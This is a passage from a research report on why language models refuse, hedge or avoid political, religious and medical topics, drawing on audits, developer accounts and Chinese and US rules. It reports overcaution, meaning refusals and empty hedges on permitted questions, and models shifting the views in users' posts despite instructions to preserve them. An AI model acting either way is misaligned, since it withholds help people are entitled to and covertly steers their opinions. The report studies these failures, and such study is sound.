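A model may also respond differently depending on whom a request is about. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for hateful requests and inserted each of 41 groups into each one, producing 32,800 prompts. They gave the prompts to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

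Because the models should refuse these requests, the results measure how evenly they protect people rather than how often they avoid legitimate discussion. The models refused requests targeting Mexicans more often than those targeting Americans, Canadians or French people. Among religious groups, they refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims and least often when they were Taoists. They usually refused requests targeting transgender people more often than those targeting men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

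When the researchers added a transgender identity to a religion or nationality that drew few refusals on its own, the refusal rate was often much higher.

The small models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained showed a similar pattern even on harmless prompts. This pattern could both protect a group from abuse and make a model less likely to discuss that group. Khorramrouz and Levy used only harmful requests, so their study can't show whether the models they tested also avoided ordinary questions about Mexicans or Jews.

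### The language of the question

Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English, according to an audit by Urman and Makhortykh (2025) that Timoneda cites. A rule about Putin applied equally in both languages could not produce that gap. When Dai and colleagues first tested DeepSeek on Taiwan, in February 2025, it refused in Chinese, English, Spanish and French, but not in Russian.

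Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for broader patterns in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. They gave 26 models 864 questions from surveys covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classified 29 questions as sensitive, on matters such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 47 as benign. The models had to answer on the survey's scale, and a small AI grader identified refusals.

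Fully trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. A model could decline the benign question about how important family is in your life because it has no family. The difference of 11.5 percentage points is therefore a better measure of caution about sensitive subjects than the 23.9%. Questions about LGBTQ+ people drew the most refusals, at 42%.

Switching from English to the local language made models more or less cautious depending on the prompt's wording. Models told to imagine being, say, Iranian refused less in Persian than in English, but models asked how an average Iranian would respond refused more. The researchers suggest that safety training, which is mostly in English, leaves models poor at judging what is risky in other languages.

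The researchers also compared refusals across the training stages of OLMo 3, a family of open models with public versions from each stage. The 32-billion-parameter model refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after learning from example answers, 18.6% after direct preference optimization, and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The first doubling fits the idea that models learn from preference data to avoid subjects. But refusals nearly doubled again in the final stage, which the researchers describe as using verifiable rewards. Such rewards usually go to answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, so raters' discomfort with controversy probably doesn't explain the second increase.

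A refusal doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the answer. Zahraei and colleagues examined the probabilities that each model assigned to the possible answers at the moment it refused. They scored the resulting prediction against the real survey results:

score = 1 − |model's prediction − survey average| / length of the scale

On sensitive questions, the predictions behind refusals scored 0.718, while the answers models gave scored 0.690. The models had apparently learned something about public opinion in these countries but did not include it in their answers. The gap is small, though, and the difference in average scores disappeared on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions.

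Google's 2022 instructions for LaMDA had raters mark down medical advice, but *HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026) tested models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages and found almost no explicit refusals. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall, with a high of 2% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The questions came from medical test sets, and models might respond differently to a worried patient, but developers have evidently not made medicine as a whole off limits.

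### One model, two answers about abortion

Timoneda classified 76% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers on abortion as refusals. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that the same model refused less than 1% of their survey questions across all topics. Abortion accounted for 2 of their 23 combinations of topic and country. If each combination had a similar number of questions, the model's refusal rate on abortion could hardly have been above 12%, even if every refusal had been about abortion.

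Both results can be correct because the prompts differed. DeepSeek gave a rating when the prompt requested one, but when a user asked whether abortion should be legal, it usually described the debate without taking a side, which Timoneda counted as a refusal. The 76% figure therefore doesn't show how often DeepSeek declines to discuss abortion. The near-zero refusal rate isn't evidence of openness either, because a user learns nothing about abortion from a rating of 1 to 5.

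Haiku shows the opposite pattern. It refused to give a rating on 72% of the abortion questions. But when Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked for written answers in another part of the study, at least one AI judge could place every one of Haiku's answers on the political scale. Some of these answers may have been hedges that the judges scored as neutral. Even so, a model that refuses to give a rating may still write about the subject.

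The rates change again when the user asks for help with writing, as in Anthropic's even-handedness test. In 2026, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reported similar measures for newer models.

| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals | Volunteered opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
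| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

Grok 4.3 refused only 10% of these requests, but declined to give a position in 85% of its answers in Timoneda's abortion conversations. Writing someone else's argument doesn't require Grok to give its own position, so it can avoid giving one without refusing the request.

Models refuse even less when the user has already written something. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion and gun control. Only a few refused, because of offensive content. But the models changed the views in the posts despite instructions to preserve them, for example by shifting texts in favour of gun control and against atheism, and an audit of refusals would not detect these changes.

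### What auditors count as silence

As open refusals become rarer, audit results depend more on whether auditors count other ways of not answering. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite openly refused 5.4% of the questions that came with a biography, but it gave a usable rating for only 59%, even after repeated attempts. Most of the missing answers were overviews of the issue that gave no rating. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues let the model write ten times as much, but that didn't help. Gemini therefore failed to answer about 5% or 41% of the questions, depending on the definition. If the overviews were informative, the lower figure is the better estimate of how often it avoided the subject.

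Word lists miss implicit refusals, in which a model doesn't say that it is refusing. GPT-5 might offer a summary in place of the text it was asked to repeat, and a Qwen model might do something else entirely. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, between 22% and 34% of the coded refusals by Qwen models were implicit. The share was 20% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 10% or less for most other models. A word list would therefore undercount refusals by Qwen models more than those by most other models.

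Requests for clarification are harder still to classify. "What do you mean by abortion rights?" could be a sincere attempt to help or a way of avoiding the question. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that such requests were concentrated in responses to prompts where users stated their identity, which suggests that ambiguous questions did not cause them.

Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), three simulated users discussed each of 38 topics with every model. When the users asked directly for an opinion, Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations, but it refused all three users on only 3 topics (7.9%). The 29.8% figure is a better guide to what a user will experience, while the 7.9% figure better reflects which subjects are completely closed. When the users argued for a position instead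 of asking for one, refusals fell to 1% or less for every model.

AI judges make most of these decisions, and they are much better at recognizing full refusals than partial refusals or compliance. Khorramrouz and Levy compared the AI labels with those of human annotators using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Full refusals scored 98.4 out of 100, partial refusals 55.9 and compliance 53.5. The AI grader used by Zahraei and colleagues sometimes mistook an answer for a refusal when the model surrounded its rating with long hedges.

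Judges also agree more on some models' answers than on others'. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, three AI judges sorted answers into complete refusals, partial refusals, compliance and failures. Each judge matched the majority verdict at least 95% of the time on answers from a small Llama model, but 78% to 86% of the time on answers from OLMo 7B. In *Framing the Narrative*, pairs of judges put a written answer in the same category (for, against or neutral) 70% to 78% of the time for open-weight models, but 40% to 58% of the time for the three closed models. If judges disagree this often about an answer's direction, auditors will struggle to tell a balanced survey of views from hedging without substance.

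Timoneda's two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also two of the six systems under test. They agreed on 93.9% of classifications, and the main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone, which makes favouritism towards their own answers less of a concern. But both judges were instructed to count a balanced survey of views as a refusal, so their agreement doesn't show that the category accurately measures how often models decline to answer.

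Few of these audits compare requests of similar risk. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) does so for Chinese models by comparing how often they refuse political requests and non-political requests of matched severity. It also has each model label requests by whether they would mobilize people, then measures how often the model refuses the ones it labelled as not mobilizing. The first estimates of this rate are provisional because they combine labels given in Chinese with refusals in English.

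The same approach could help explain GPT-5's refusal to repeat the article "Medical abortion". The refusal cited the dosages and medical instructions. An auditor could ask GPT-5 to repeat articles about other drugs with equally detailed dosages, 100 times each. If it refused those about as often, medical detail would be the likely reason. If it repeated them, the subject of abortion would be the better explanation.

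## What changed when developers rewrote the rules, and what else causes silence

Unlike outside auditors, developers know both what they told their raters and how the finished model behaves. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an explanation of why one of their own models was too cautious, and OpenAI and Meta have since described changes to their rules or their models' behaviour. These accounts come closest to before-and-after comparisons, although the companies changed much else at the same time.

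### Anthropic blames its raters' rewards

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report that Anthropic's previous assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. It gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that", and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. They attribute this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. Those judgments make up the harmless part of the Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which Chehbouni and colleagues later found many empty answers.

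The crowdworkers had followed their instructions, which asked only about harm. Bai and colleagues suspect that having them pick the more harmful answer, instead of the less harmful one, may also have contributed. Because the crowdworkers were marking what a model should not do, the data may have contained few examples of a model handling a hostile conversation well.

For the new assistant, Anthropic stopped using human judgments of harm. It gave a model trained only to be helpful about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model answered each prompt, then went through several rounds of criticizing its answer using one of 16 written principles and rewriting it. Anthropic then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. An AI grader compared pairs of the new model's answers, again using the principles. Anthropic combined the grader's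 choices with about 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness to train a reward model.

Bai and colleagues describe the resulting assistant as "virtually never evasive". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, for example, it says no and explains why the idea is false and harmful. But they don't report how often either assistant evaded questions, and most of their prompts were provocations. An assistant that responds well to a racist question might still deflect when someone asks whether abortion should be legal.

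The improvement fits the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic changed several things at once. The new assistant learned to imitate thoughtful answers before reinforcement learning began, whereas the comparison model had only been pretrained. The rewritten answers were already rarely evasive before the AI grader compared any answers, so good examples may account for much of the improvement. Anthropic also reworded some principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive answers.

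Anthropic changed the instructions only for the people comparing the finished models. A cleaner test would have changed only the crowdworkers' instructions and retrained the old assistant. The new instructions told people to choose, between two equally harmless answers, the one that was less evasive and explained its objections. The assistant trained on harm judgments had seemed far more harmless than one trained only to be helpful under the old instructions, but the gap was much smaller under the new ones. The harmlessness score of the assistant trained on harm judgments also fell late in training, which Bai and colleagues attribute to its growing evasiveness.

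So a short addition to the instructions probably changed how people judged evasive answers. The instructions weren't the only difference, though. The new judgments came from workers at Surge AI, while the old ones came mainly from workers on Upwork and Mechanical Turk, and the underlying models had improved. The comparison also doesn't show how the new wording would affect a model's answers, because nobody trained a model on judgments made under it.

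Anthropic's case is the best evidence that raters can teach a model to avoid controversial questions, even when the only problem with their instructions is that they don't discourage empty answers.

### OpenAI blames missing instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) links labelers' instructions to avoidance more loosely. It says that after training on human feedback, OpenAI's models sometimes behaved badly on both safe and unsafe requests, and that this "can arise when instructions to labelers were underspecified". Two sentences later, it gives refusing innocuous requests and hedging excessively as examples of bad behaviour on safe requests.

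Together, these sentences imply that vague instructions can cause overcaution. But OpenAI doesn't say that this happened in GPT-4, and it doesn't identify the missing instructions or measure their effect. Its example of overcaution is also about health and legality, not politics. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 replied that it could not provide information on obtaining "illegal or harmful products". A later version warned about smoking, then suggested discount shops and airports.

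OpenAI supplied the missing detail through an AI grader, an early form of the rule-based rewards that Mu and colleagues later tested. The grader received a written rubric and could classify an answer as a proper refusal, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer that didn't refuse. OpenAI rewarded the model for not refusing requests known to be safe. It also added training examples and made other improvements, so we can't tell from the report how much of the change came from clearer instructions.

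OpenAI and Anthropic both blame omissions in the raters' instructions. If they are right, a developer can make a model avoid a subject without telling anybody to avoid it, just by failing to tell raters that avoidance is a fault.

### How OpenAI's public rules changed

OpenAI's 2022 guidelines for ChatGPT asked raters to favour answers that described viewpoints without taking a side. It published a first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat after the model has mentioned the scientific consensus. In the ideal reply, the model says that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade the user.

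In February 2025, OpenAI listed almost the same reply as a violation, this time to a user who had written "Taxes are bad. Change my mind". The model was supposed to argue the other side. The two examples are compatible, since only the second user asked for an argument. But a rater who had learned from the first example that politely declining to argue is a good answer would have needed the second to learn when that answer is wrong.

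The February 2025 version by OpenAI (2025) also contained the clearest rule against silence that any major developer had published. OpenAI wrote under the heading "No topic is off limits" that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject "is itself a form of agenda". A model asked for the story of Tiananmen Square should describe the 1989 massacre. The rule covered deflection and omission as well as refusal, since OpenAI's examples of violations included both an open refusal and an account of the square's role in parades and celebrations that never mentioned the massacre.

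OpenAI did not ask for opinions on disputed moral questions. When asked whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe laws, norms and different cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should take a stance on slavery or genocide. Calling a question complex violates the rules if the answer is obvious, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

One approved answer is harder to reconcile with the rule. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the model may reply that it has no opinion, offer to present different perspectives, and ask why the user wants to know. This reply gives no information about affirmative action. Another approved answer summarizes the arguments on both sides. Raters who treated the two answers as equally good would have no reason to prefer the summary, and might prefer the first answer if they also cared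 about brevity.

The rule also had low authority because OpenAI made it a guideline, which a developer or user can override implicitly. Objectivity was a user-level default, which only an explicit instruction can override. A company can therefore stop its shopping assistant from discussing abortion without breaking the Spec.

OpenAI (2025) kept the rule unchanged in the October 2025 version. By then it had promised that in its own consumer products, customization and localization would not override anything above guideline level, except to comply with the law. This promise protected objectivity but not "No topic is off limits", which was only a guideline. OpenAI partly filled that gap with a separate instruction that ChatGPT should not let third-party customization introduce omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

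The latest version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the document was reorganized around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also removed much of its detailed style guidance and added advice on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want. A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, explains that objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model may not adopt one just because it guesses the user would like it.

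Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. One criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. If so, they will be little help in deciding whether a reply about affirmative action is balanced or empty.

### Did the models change with the rules?

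OpenAI's own evaluation used too few prompts for each part of its Model Spec to show whether the rule on controversial topics worked. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested models on 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec, an average of fewer than three per part. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and also had the highest overall compliance, 89%. It led older models partly because OpenAI had trained those models before writing some of the rules in the test.

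*SpecEval* (2025), an outside test, used 2,360 prompts to check 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's models tended to do better on rules about avoiding judgmental refusals and presenting varied political opinions than on rules about political manipulation and regulated advice. This is encouraging, but the test did not compare models trained before and after OpenAI adopted the rules.

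OpenAI's rule against avoiding topics did not end the avoidance. GPT-4.1 was still refusing to recite Wikipedia's article on abortion more than six months after OpenAI declared that no topic was off limits. The refusal may not have broken the rule, since OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* made an exception for significant harm, which might cover medical dosages. OpenAI also says it usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, so a delay was to be expected. It adds that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec.

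Meta reported a larger change in April 2025, when it announced Llama 4. It said the new models refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. On fewer than 1% of a set of debated questions, the models answered one side but refused the other. Meta also said that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3.

These figures can't show what part raters played, because Meta changed the architecture, pretraining data and sequence of training stages between the two models. Its suggested system prompt for Llama 4, the instructions the model receives before the user's message, also included an instruction not to refuse political prompts. If Meta included that line in its test, some of the improvement came from that direct instruction. Researchers outside Meta who used other tasks, including Anthropic and Macmillan-Scott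 and colleagues, found more refusals.

### Five other causes

A model can't say much about a subject that its developer filtered out of its pretraining text. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Its builders had discarded every page containing a word on a blocklist. This filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including some that were neither sexual nor offensive. A model trained on the remaining pages could give thin answers about gay or lesbian people even if raters rewarded full ones.

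A system prompt can also make a model avoid a subject without any change to the model itself. In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for xAI's Grok contained an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the line. OpenAI has promised not to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. If it keeps that promise, system prompts are less likely to cause such silence in ChatGPT.

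A company can also use separate filters to block questions before they reach the model or delete answers afterwards. Google began restricting its chatbot's answers to election questions before the 2024 elections. Users who asked about candidates received a stock message suggesting they try Google Search.

AI graders can have habits that nobody wrote into their instructions. Anthropic's 2022 assistant, when trained for too long on AI judgments, became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many of its answers. In another version, the grader reasoned in writing before choosing between answers and was nearly certain almost every time. Bai and colleagues had to limit the grader's stated confidence to between 40% and 60% to keep the assistant's answers from becoming more extreme. A grader that rated answers higher for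 including disclaimers about complexity could likewise fill a model's political answers with them.

Unlike the other causes, law affects a model only indirectly, by giving companies reasons to install filters, remove data or instruct raters differently. A model's silence on a subject can therefore be due to both the law and the raters.

### What the Chinese and American rules require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. The measures also apply to raters. A company that uses human labelling during development must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, train its labellers, and check samples of their work.

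A technical document issued in February 2024 added numerical tests. Companies need a bank of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. They need another 500 or more that it should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A company that blocked all questions about Chinese politics would probably fail the second test.

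The same document required at least one reviewer to approve each item labelled for safety. New national standards came into force in November 2025, including one on the security of data labelling. Raters in China therefore work under content rules required by law, though the companies' actual instructions remain private.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma.

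The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that turned the policy from a statement of principle into contract terms, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The policy doesn't regulate the chatbots that companies offer to the public, though a company may prefer to train one model for everybody.

To a rater, the neutrality principle resembles an instruction to take no side, which a refusal can satisfy. The truth-seeking principle discourages refusals on questions of fact, but does less to discourage them on questions such as whether abortion should be legal. A cautious supplier could meet the order's wording with either an informative survey of views or an empty hedge. The order may help researchers, because it lets suppliers show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications and evaluations. If suppliers published more of these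 documents, researchers could more easily rule out some other causes of silence.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should leave a different pattern.

| Cause | What an investigator should find |
|---|---|
| Raters' instructions | Silence first appears when the developer trains on raters' judgments. It remains in downloaded copies and may spread to similar-looking subjects. |
| Pretraining text | The model knows little about the subject even before it learns to answer questions, and asking differently doesn't help. |
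| System prompt | Silence disappears when the same model runs without the prompt. |
| Separate filter | The same stock message appears each time, often triggered by a name or word, and survives when the company replaces the model. |
| AI grader | Similar phrases appear across unrelated subjects, and they change when the developer replaces the grader but keeps the rules. |
| Law | Companies under the same law avoid the same subjects, or one company's product behaves differently across borders. |

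These patterns can overlap. If a downloaded model still avoids a subject, the cause could be example answers, an AI grader or human raters. An investigator needs copies of the model from each stage of training to distinguish these causes, and few developers release them.

Google's silence on elections is the easier of two documented cases to explain. The company announced the restriction in advance, and its chatbot, Gemini, gave the same stock reply to very different questions. TechCrunch found in March 2025 that Gemini sometimes refused even to identify the sitting US president and vice president. Raters who had learned to mark down opinions would have no reason to mark down that fact. The restriction had also outlasted several generations of the underlying model, as one would expect of a filter or a standing product rule. Google's 2022 rating instructions for LaMDA had already discouraged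 claims about the integrity of elections, but the later restriction explains this silence even if raters' scores had no effect.

DeepSeek's silence on Tiananmen Square came partly from a filter in its app and partly from the model itself. When people asked about the subject in the app, the usual reply was "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." (OpenAI's February 2025 Spec used those exact words as an example of a violation.) The app sometimes began a real answer and then deleted it, which points to a filter. Wired tested copies of the same model outside the app in January 2025 and found that the deletions stopped, but some answers still avoided the subject or repeated the Chinese government's position.

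Missing training text probably doesn't explain the rest, since the model had started to give real answers before the app removed them. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of the model retrained to discuss roughly 300 censored topics, and it answered questions about them freely. This is weaker evidence, because the retraining may have taught the model some facts as well as getting it to state them.

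The law test is more informative. In the Wikipedia tests, DeepSeek refused articles on censored subjects about as often in English as in Chinese, while GPT-5 refused almost none. Refusals followed the developer's country more closely than the user's language, so they probably originate in Chinese law, acting through both a filter and training. Human raters may have been involved in the training, since the law sets requirements for them, but example answers or an AI grader could have produced the same behaviour.

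### Is the training method to blame?

Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) argues that RLHF itself is not to blame for over-refusal, and that over-refusal has become less common. On this view, models like Llama 2 refused harmless requests because of the training data their developers chose, and developers have since learned to choose better.

Anthropic's experience supports the first part of this argument. Bai and colleagues kept the same reinforcement-learning settings and largely the same procedure, but replaced the judgments of harm and the starting model. The earlier assistant gave canned refusals, while the new one explained itself. Mu and colleagues also cut refusals of safe prompts by changing how they rewarded the model. Neither change could have worked if reinforcement learning itself made refusals inevitable.

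Developers are responsible for the data, but the method can make a mistake in it worse by amplifying a slight preference for refusing and extending it to other subjects. Anthropic's crowdworkers wanted harmless answers to provocations, and the resulting assistant avoided controversial questions.

The claim that over-refusal has declined is most convincing for harmless requests that merely sound dangerous and for medical questions, which recent models hardly ever refuse. Meta's figures suggest a decline on political subjects too, but progress there has been uneven. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, refused most survey questions about abortion but very few about Gaza. A general improvement in training can lower a model's average refusal rate while hardly changing how often it refuses questions on a particular subject.
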